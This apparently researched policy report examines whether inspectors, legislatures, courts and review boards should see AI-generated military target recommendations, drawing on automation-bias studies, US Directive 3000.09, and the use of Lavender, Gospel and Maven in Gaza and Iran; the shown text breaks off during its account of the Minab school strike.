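# Access for Oversight Bodies to AI-Generated Mission Recommendations

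## AI mission recommendations and the bodies that oversee them

A mission recommendation is an AI system's proposal that a person or unit carry out an operation, or choose a target, weapon, time or method for one. Armed forces and intelligence agencies get these proposals from decision-support systems, which are software that informs or proposes decisions that a person formally makes. This person, called the approving officer, has the authority to accept, change or reject the proposal. The proposal and the officer's response are normally secret, which raises the question of who, if anyone, outside the chain of command should see them, such as inspectors, legislators, judges or independent reviewers.

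*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. A simple older tool might use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly, an example from *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an inspector could redo the calculation by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

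Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the AI-based systems by function. Descriptive systems collect and present past data, predictive systems estimate how likely various outcomes are, and prescriptive systems propose a course of action. Many systems do more than one of these. Strictly speaking, only prescription yields a mission recommendation, but the categories are not sharply separated. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly scored people in Pakistan from their phone metadata to find likely couriers for terrorist organizations. Those scores informed drone strikes, though probably as only one part of the process. A score does not propose an action, but once high scores single out people for attention, scoring largely amounts to nominating targets, and a review limited to explicit proposals would miss it.

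### From sensor data to damage assessment

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe an invented but realistic case that shows where recommendations enter a strike. The system first combines sensor data: intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement. Commercial products already do similar work. MetaConstellation, from the US software company Palantir, merges feeds from satellites, radars and acoustic detectors, and the company Primer markets software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points. At this stage the system proposes an interpretation of the data, such as that a shape is a vehicle or that a voice belongs to a commander. Intelligence analysts can correct the interpretation by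 checking the raw data, but they may have little reason to do so. Wood and colleagues warn that a poorly trained language system could flag a harmless local expression as suspect.

The system then gives the analysts a ranked list of nominated targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians and buildings. A targeting analyst chooses from the list and can drop an entry or promote one from further down. Much of the selection is done before a commander sees anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's estimate that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

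The analyst then asks the software for ways to match weapons to the target, a process called weaponeering. The software proposes combinations of available platforms and munitions that keep the risk to civilians and friendly forces low. The analyst can change the terms of the request. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in the area. The revised proposal has a munition with a larger blast radius and a higher-stakes estimate of collateral damage. The strike now has two recommendations, and the first was replaced because the target was about to move, not because an officer rejected it on its merits.

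At the approval stage, the machine provides the estimate on the screen. The commander and a military lawyer (in US forces, a judge advocate) weigh the chance that the target will escape against the added risk to civilians. The lawyer can advise against the strike, and the commander can refuse it or send it back for other options. The time they spend on this varies enormously. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a report in *The New Yorker* that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it with Maven, the Palantir-built targeting platform that US forces used in the war with Iran. The number of clicks indicates how little the software requires of its user, but it is a poor measure of deliberation, since an officer may think for an hour between two clicks.

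During the strike, software may suggest when to fire, and the weapon may steer itself for the last part of its flight. Whether anyone can still call off the strike depends on the weapon. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it dives on its target, gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

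Damage assessment is the last step in the sequence. Wood and colleagues list it among the tasks that developers may give to AI in uncrewed combat aircraft. The AI proposes a finding that the strike destroyed, damaged or missed the target, and analysts can overrule the finding if they have other evidence. A finding that the target survived is also a reason to strike again, so it may lead to a new recommendation.

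Real operations follow this order less neatly. Several systems may work on the same strike, each using another's output, in what Nadibaidze and colleagues describe as "kill webs" of sensors, software and data. An overseer who asks for "the recommendation" may therefore receive only the last system's output, while the doubtful identification that started the process is stored in a different system.

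### Three things called oversight

Governments and companies use the word "oversight" for three different arrangements. Often they mean that a human, the approving officer, looked at the proposal before anyone acted on it. They may also mean checks by internal overseers, which are bodies inside the ministry or agency that examine its conduct, or review by an external overseer, which is a body that does not answer to the ministry or agency. The debate about access concerns the internal and external overseers, because the approving officer already has the recommendation.

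The case for wider access depends partly on how much protection the approving officer provides. Only someone involved in the decision can refuse a strike in the minutes before it happens, and the officer knows the tactical situation better than any later reviewer will. But a review would also have to examine the officer's own conduct, because people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, a habit researchers call automation bias. Nadibaidze and colleagues worry that a person in the loop can become a rubber stamp. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the system has already framed the choice before the officer considers it, and that repeated deference may erode the skill needed to assess a target without the system.

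Automation may also remove an informal check on mission planning. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it brings together many people with different expertise. For example, a planner who knows the munitions can object to a proposal from one who knows the building. If a single system replaces several of those planners, their disagreements disappear, and so do the records of drafts and objections that an investigator might have used.

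### The overseers and their access

Inside a ministry, an inspector general investigates misconduct, waste and rule violations, usually with more independence from commanders than other officials have. A testing office judges whether equipment works in realistic conditions. In the Pentagon, this is the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also makes the director responsible for standards on the data that weapons programs collect after a system enters service. Legal advisers check weapons and operations against domestic law and the law of war, but a lawyer who cleared a strike took part in the decision and so makes a poor reviewer of it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed another internal check, a "responsible AI officer" in military units who would document system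 flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority, much as the services already report accidents.

There are four main kinds of external overseers. Legislative committees control budgets, write the law and question ministers, though few of their members are technical specialists. National auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States, examine whether programs deliver what the public paid for. Courts rule on legality, but only when somebody brings a case and has enough information to argue it. Independent review bodies, such as Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, are standing groups of experts, set up by statute, that examine whether secret activities are lawful or proper.

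A body's title reveals little about what it can see. That depends on its grade of access, of which there are four:

- **Being notified.** The agency decides what to send and the overseer receives it. US law, for instance, requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and reasons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* records.
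- **Asking for records.** The overseer chooses the subject, and the agency can decline. A committee might write to the ministry for the ranked target list behind a strike that killed civilians, and get a summary instead.
- **Compelling production.** The agency has a legal duty to hand the material over. A judge, for example, might order the ministry to produce the same list, along with the collateral damage estimate that the commander saw.
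- **Opening the systems directly.** The overseer's staff log in and search for themselves. They could pull every recommendation from a given week, including ones that officers rejected and that no committee would have known to ask about.

In practice, direct access lets an overseer search the agency's records itself, whereas compelling production leaves the search to the agency. Even an overseer with strong powers of compulsion has to know that a document exists, or describe it well enough for the agency to find it. This matters more with software than with paper files, because a decision-support system may produce many proposals that never lead to a strike, and a pattern of bad proposals may be visible only across the whole set.

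### Autonomous weapons and the scope of Directive 3000.09

Public debate and US policy on military AI have centered on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, arguably met that definition. Semi-autonomous weapons differ in who selects the targets. They are intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

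Policy can change whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous, even when the hardware stays the same. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can find and track targets and coordinate with one another, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to engage. Just Security infers from this that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one.

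A decision-support system differs from both kinds of weapon because its output goes to a person, and it need not be connected to equipment that could physically act on that output. With an autonomous weapon, the main worry is whether the machine will behave reliably once nobody is directing it, whereas with a system that nominates targets, Wood and colleagues argue, people may hand over the morally serious part of the decision while formally still making the decision themselves. Because the output goes to a person, a reviewer can also compare each recommendation with the human decision that followed, provided that someone kept a record of both.

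In practice, one operation can involve both kinds of system. A scenario in Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. If software had nominated the formation, anyone investigating a wrongful strike would need to know both what the software proposed and what the drones did.

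The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023, covers only part of this subject. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the department's policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out about the 2012 version. Three senior officials must approve any autonomous weapon outside a few exempt categories before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

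The gap comes from an exclusion near the start of the 2023 text, which says the directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover software that analyzes intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They are broadly right, but the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to an operator, prioritize selected targets or time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The directive therefore covers software in a missile launcher that highlights a probable tank, but most likely not software in a headquarters that ranks two hundred probable tanks and passes the list to the same launcher's crew. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate departmental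 dictionary, so lawyers have some room to argue about software closely tied to a particular weapon.

Coverage would have brought real obligations. Semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic testing and legal review, and their designers must use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit. But these weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, and a recommending system that leaves the choice of target to an operator would presumably have been exempt too. It is also unclear whether "relevant personnel" includes anyone outside the department.

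Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the exclusion reflects a flawed presumption that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact. The presumption has some basis, since an officer who can say no is a safeguard that a fully autonomous weapon lacks. But the safeguard is only as good as the officer's scrutiny, and the directive does not require anyone to check the quality of that scrutiny for software outside a weapon.

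Congress's reporting requirements for this policy have the same limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, besides giving notice of changes to the directive, the Pentagon must send the defense committees an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. That subject does not include systems that nominate targets for conventional aircraft.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September. A House defense bill would extend the directive to planning and target development. Even a much broader version would apply to only one department. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

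## The argument for giving overseers the records

The case for letting an independent body see mission recommendations rests on five premises:

1. A recommendation shapes the decision even when a person takes it.
2. An approving officer under time pressure will miss some of its errors.
3. The agency should not be the only judge of its own errors.
4. Assigning responsibility and correcting faults require someone to reconstruct what happened.
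5. A briefing or summary cannot replace the record.

If recommendations had no influence, or if officers caught every mistake, an overseer could review the officers' decisions and ignore the software. The other premises are about who should do the checking and what they need to do it. The evidence on missed errors is more mixed than many participants in the debate assume, and the claim about summaries is true only in a limited form.

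### How a recommendation shapes a decision

US commanders emphasize the human decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 statement quoted by CSET, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The law partly supports him. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that commanders and states remain responsible for an operation whether or not they used AI. On this view, only the commander's decision matters, and the software's proposal has no more legal standing than a staff officer's remark.

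The law of war generally judges commanders partly by what they knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. If software selected and ranked that information, nobody can apply this test properly without seeing what the software showed the commander.

Much of the selection also happens before a commander sees anything. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that this goes beyond ordinary automation bias, in which the commander at least sees the other plausible targets but gives the system's recommendation too much weight.

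Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this pull in medicine in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and their influence grew when time was short.

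In an Australian experiment, labels that imitated AI object recognition made no statistically significant difference to participants' choices. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 military cadets and trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. In one set of clips, participants chose correctly far less often when the stranger carried a camera rather than a rifle, and accurate labels did not fix this.

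Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes, and the participants had also been told that the labels might be wrong. This limits the premise. But a gunner watching live video has an independent view of the target, while an officer working from a ranked list may have none and never sees what the software ranked too low.

AI recommendations also affect how many decisions to strike are made. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, observes that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that might identify 50 in a day. Even if each strike were lawful, the total destruction could be far greater. Shereshevsky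 says this argument is theoretical, but if it is right, an overseer who examines strikes one at a time will miss the increase in total destruction.

### What the experiments show about missed errors

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found such aversion. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions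 that this is a single study.

The comparison between trust in software and trust in a colleague's advice is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker evidence on whether they miss errors, because someone can trust software less than a colleague and still approve a bad recommendation from either.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, directly measured how often people miss errors. They had 236 West Point cadets classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, the cadets received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which might be wrong, and could change their answer or keep it. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. In the easier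 rounds, where a careful look would settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent.

Those percentages include the many trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives a rate of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their aversion, because the count seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The number of trials is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were counted.

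Distrust of automated output can still be deadly. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A reviewer therefore needs to see good recommendations that people overrode as well as bad ones they followed.

The effect of time pressure is less certain than the premise suggests. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then answered again. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. When the system was wrong, accuracy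 fell by 44 percent of its starting level after a 2-second look and by 31 percent after a 10-second look. The difference between the two viewing times was not statistically significant, but the experiment included only two system errors per condition and so had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Rosbach and colleagues found that people abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong AI estimate in about 7 percent of cases. A deadline did not make this more common, but it did make the resulting mistakes larger.

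Expertise helps people resist automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. But training does not guarantee protection. NEJM Clinician describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI instruction worked through six fictitious cases with ChatGPT available. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

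Warnings take less effort than outside review, but they too are only partly effective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which a simulated system gave wrong advice on some samples. People misclassified 4 percent of those samples when working alone, 35 percent with the system's help, and 32 percent with its help after a warning. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the error rate was 15 percent with it and 24 percent without it.

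Older studies found larger effects. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that participants in simulated strikes reversed their identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed with them at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an earlier study of 27 radiologists, who were first shown ten correct AI suggestions in a row to build trust. A wrong suggestion then cut the share of correct mammogram ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

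The premise holds in a weaker form, since trained people often resist bad advice but still accept some of it. In several of these studies, participants also committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's. An approving officer who sees the recommendation first has less to compare it with. The number of errors to catch depends on the system. Just Security reports that in early tests, the Maven targeting platform correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Newer versions are presumably better.

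### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" to explain why an agency's usual overseers may struggle to find such errors. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) describes the outer box as the traditional secrecy of national security work. The inner box is an AI system whose workings people cannot readily inspect. With only one box, some scrutiny is still possible, because outsiders can experiment with an opaque commercial product and a cleared inspector can question the analyst behind a secret decision. With both, outsiders cannot get to the software, and insiders have a system that they may not understand.

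In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers will have trouble tracing the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Patel adds that legislators may not learn why a weapon failed or whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

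Self-assessment can fail even when an agency acts in good faith. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that an agency may judge the effects of a strike through the same data systems that informed the strike. If a faulty feed marked a house as a command post, a damage assessment built on that feed may record a destroyed command post. Agencies also have ordinary reasons to delay reporting bad news, and Just Security notes that the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

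Outsiders may also be poor judges. Deeks herself expects Congress to have little interest in the work while both parties see AI as the key to competing with China, and Patel doubts that members and their staffs have the expertise. An internal testing office will usually understand the system better than any committee.

This is a serious objection to relying on legislatures, but the premise is only that the agency should not be the sole judge. Deeks proposes a statute on high-risk systems, reports to Congress modeled on those for covert action, and an expert board. The board could follow the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is independent and can see classified material, although it sits within the executive branch. A similar body could satisfy the premise even if no legislator saw the records. An inspector general might too, provided that the ministry could not block an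 inquiry or deny the office adequate staff.

### Reconstructing what happened

Suppose a strike hits a clinic. The map may have been out of date, the software may have misread a current image, or the officer may have ignored a warning on the screen. The damage looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ, and disciplining the officer will not correct the map. Annett and Giordano argue that the more autonomy a system has, the more authority spreads among designers, commanders and operators, and the harder it becomes to attribute the result to anyone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore propose that the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and preserve logs and readable traces of the system's reasoning. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* proposes incident reports, which would serve the same purpose.

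Even a complete record may not explain why a model produced its answer. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that people may be unable to interpret or audit the basis of such decisions with much confidence. An inquiry into the clinic can still make considerable progress without that explanation if investigators know what data the model received, what it produced and what the officer did next. Comparing similar cases may also show whether the fault recurs.

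Reconstructing a decision also invites hindsight bias, because people who know how an event turned out tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. An officer might reasonably approve 40 strikes at a displayed confidence of 80 percent. If one of them kills a family, an inspector who reads "80 percent" beside the photographs may think the officer was reckless. The record makes this worse by giving the inspector a number to focus on, but without it the inspector would have only the outcome and the participants' memories, which hindsight also distorts. Reviewers can reduce the bias by judging some files before they learn the result and by including strikes that went well.

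Officers who expect a review may also start to protect themselves. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes the temptation to defer to the AI. Commanders who follow their own judgment and err may look negligent, while those who follow the AI can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. Outside review could strengthen that incentive and so increase the automation bias it was meant to guard against. Officers might also turn down lawful strikes or keep their doubts out of the file.

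Agreeing with the machine is the safe course for officers if reviewers look only at refusals and disasters, but it protects them less if reviewers also ask them to justify routine approvals. There is some evidence that stakes change behavior. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice, most of it wrong, almost stopped admitting that they did not know an answer. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants sought the advice less and answered more accurately, though they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. A reward in an experiment is a weak substitute for the prospect of a military inquiry, so some concern about defensive officers remains.

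### Why a summary is not enough

If an agency accepted all of this but offered its overseers a briefing instead of the records, the briefing could hide important facts. In the early Maven tests, the system's accuracy on tanks was 60 percent overall but 30 percent in snow. An official who gave a committee only the first figure would have told the truth, but the committee would have had no reason to ask about winter. Similarly, the two error rates for the West Point cadets, 3.9 and about 8 percent, are both correct, but overseers would need the underlying trials to see what each one counts. A summary also omits whatever its author thought unimportant, which may include the proposals that officers rejected.

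Few overseers, however, could read full records. Patel asks whether Congress should receive everything these systems produce, an inventory, or a set of case studies, and whether members could evaluate any of it. Existing models for notifying Congress are designed for separate, identifiable actions, but a decision-support system may run continuously. Sharing the records with more people also increases the chance of a leak.

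These difficulties count against sending every record to every overseer, but not against giving overseers a right to check summaries against the records. A financial auditor works mostly from a company's accounts but can ask for the invoices, which makes the accounts more credible. Overseers of mission recommendations could likewise rely mainly on summaries, as long as the agency did not choose which ones they could check.

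### Software that errs less than people do

Perhaps the software deserves less suspicion than the planners it replaces. Shereshevsky acknowledges that military AI may get better at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Hua and colleagues stress that in the face-matching experiment, people using the system did worse in every condition than the system would have done alone. Software can also log each step automatically, whereas much conventional planning happens in unrecorded conversations. It seems odd to single out the more accurate and better documented method for inspection.

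Better logs, though, make inspection easier, and someone has to verify the claim that AI is more accurate. A more accurate system can also make more mistakes in total if it produces more targets. At Shereshevsky's illustrative rates, a human process that produces 100 targets a year and errs on 10 percent of them makes 10 mistakes a year, while a system with a tenth of that error rate that produces 50 targets a day makes about 180. The argument also applies to human planners, whose records should be improved if they are worse.

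### How far the argument reaches

The premises support access for at least one body that the agency does not control, and that access has to cover original records, including those of rejected recommendations. A court, a legislative committee, a board of experts or a well-protected inspector general could each qualify under these premises, though they would differ in their skills and in the risks they pose to secrecy.

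The argument also does not settle when overseers should see the records. Early review might stop a fault before the software repeats it in many more proposals, but review during an operation may disrupt it. How much access overseers need depends on their purpose. A sample may be enough to expose a pattern of bad recommendations, while an inquiry into a single wrongful death may need every record the agency kept.

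## AI target recommendations in Gaza and Iran, and who could check them

The wars in Gaza and Iran are among the best-documented cases of armed forces using AI to recommend targets on a large scale. To compare them, it helps to ask what the software recommended, what the approving officer did with the recommendation, what record exists, and who else could see it. For both wars, most of the public answers come from journalists and their anonymous sources, because the militaries have kept the records secret.

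### Gaza: Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military reportedly used several programs to identify people, buildings and times to strike. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarizes a 2024 investigation of them by +972 Magazine, which relied on army sources. Lavender gave every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a Hamas militant. According to +972, the army used it to select more than 30,000 targets. Gospel identified houses that militants used. "Where's Daddy" alerted soldiers when an alleged militant came home, in effect recommending when and where to attack.

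Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) classes Lavender and Gospel as tools that draw inferences from data, and Fire Factory, another Israeli system, as a tool that recommends what to do. As with Skynet's scores, the distinction means little in practice, because once someone had chosen the score above which a resident counted as a militant, the software effectively produced the list. To learn why a certain man was on it, a reviewer would need his score, the data behind the score and the cutoff that applied that day.

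The magazine's sources said that the human check took about 20 seconds, just long enough to see whether the target was male or female. This could catch a woman whom the software had flagged by mistake, but not a male civilian, because the check did not include reviewing the evidence behind the score.

The sources also said that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If this means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, the list included some 3,000 people who should not have been on it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told Responsible Statecraft that the true rate could be much higher, depending on whom the army counts as a militant. She worries that the software may rely on overly broad signs, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a militant or moving house often, which displaced people in Gaza had to do. The error rate depends on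 how the testers labeled the people in the test, so an overseer would need to see the labeling as well as the percentage.

The Israeli military says that +972 exaggerated the role and impact of both systems. In its 2024 response, it described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts independently examine each target. Rosen points out that it acknowledges using AI to speed up targeting. In the first two months of the war, Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza. The dispute is therefore mostly about what happened after a target was scored and before it was struck. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open and how many nominations they rejected would do much to settle it, if the army has them.

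The reports are also hard to reconcile with the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted intelligence officers. Orders may have mattered more than trust, since personnel in a war follow their command's policy rather than deciding for themselves how far to believe the software, as participants in an experiment do. Responsible Statecraft describes the army's rules of engagement as lax.

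The army must have stored some records, at least briefly. Soldiers entered Lavender's output into Where's Daddy, and whoever arrived at the 10 percent figure must have compared a set of results with other evidence. Outsiders do not know whether the army kept the score, the data and the officer's decision together, or for how long.

Several Israeli bodies could ask to see the AI-generated recommendations. A fact-finding team under the General Staff, with officers from outside the chain of command involved, collects information about suspect incidents for the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The Advocate General's staff also advise the army on the law of targeting, so they may examine a practice they helped approve. Complainants can appeal to the Attorney General and petition the Supreme Court. The State Comptroller, Israel's national auditor,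 can examine the armed forces, and a Knesset committee questions them in closed session.

Most of these routes begin with an incident or a complaint, which makes them poorly suited to examining Lavender. A family whose house was bombed can complain about the bombing, but it has no way to learn that a relative scored above the cutoff. An investigator who takes up the complaint may find that the officer followed procedure and go no further. The Comptroller is better placed to examine the cutoff and the error rate for the whole list, because an audit can start with the system rather than an incident or a complaint.

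### Iran: the Maven Smart System

In the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven is a much broader product than Lavender. More than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

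Maven also runs language models from other companies, which makes it hard to tell which component recommended what. The Decoder writes that one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic disputes this in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, saying that the military used Claude extensively but that Claude did not draw up target lists. The accounts might be compatible if Claude ranked or summarized targets that came from elsewhere. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated in a June 2026 sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

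The declaration became public through a lawsuit against xAI. It does not explain what Grok contributed, which could be anything from nominating a target to formatting a message. To find out, an overseer would need the records of each model inside Maven as well as the platform's final output.

Several counts indicate the pace of the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives totals for the first day and first month of the joint US and Israeli operation. Just Security reports a first-day figure for the United States alone and describes it as ten times the number of targets the military could process before Maven. It also cites a 40-day count by Airwars, which tracks civilian harm.

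| Period | Targets | What the figure covers | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Targets selected by US forces, or struck in the joint campaign | More than 1,000 | Just Security; O'Connor |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | Strikes for which Grok contributed to the workflow | 500 | Just Security |
| First month | 13,000 | Targets struck in the campaign | About 430 | O'Connor |
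| 40 days | 17,000 | US and Israeli strikes together | 425 | Just Security |

The first day was more than twice as busy as the average day that followed, perhaps because planners had prepared many of its targets in advance. None of these figures counts recommendations, and they leave out the ones that officers rejected, so nobody outside the military can calculate the rejection rate. The figures also do not prove that AI caused the pace. Just Security cautions that a definite conclusion is impossible, although commanders give the software much of the credit. Defense One (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, the US commander in the region, said AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

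Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, but little is public about how officers in this war handled the AI's target proposals. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed, but that the people operating them may have been unable to keep up. Their judgment does not include how many proposals anyone examined or for how long.

There is no public error rate for Maven in the Iran war either. In early tests, the software did worse than human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times gives those results in the present tense in an article that discusses the Iran war, but they are a poor guide to the system's performance in 2026.

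In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analyzed early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI. This counts against the assumption that better software automatically makes strikes safer. It does not show that the software made strikes more dangerous, because harm can rise for other reasons, such as a decision to strike more often.

An earlier case raises doubts about the records. In early 2024, US aircraft struck sites in Iraq after an attack on a base in Jordan. According to Airwars, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped to identify the targets. The strikes killed a student named Abdul-Rahman. US officials accepted that his death was a mistake and sent a letter of condolence. When reporters asked whether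 AI had contributed to the strike that killed him, Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing", according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

Perhaps nobody had kept a record, the records did not distinguish targets found by software from those found by analysts, or the people who answered the question could not get to the files. In any of these cases, an overseer with a right to demand all records of AI-assisted strikes would have trouble, because the agency could not say which strikes the demand covered.

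### The school in Minab

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media give a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The main cause appears to be old intelligence. The school building had once been part of a neighboring military base, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One, which cites a New York Times report on the Pentagon's preliminary findings. Futurism, citing the Times's sources, reports that Central Command officers then created the target coordinates from the agency's outdated data.

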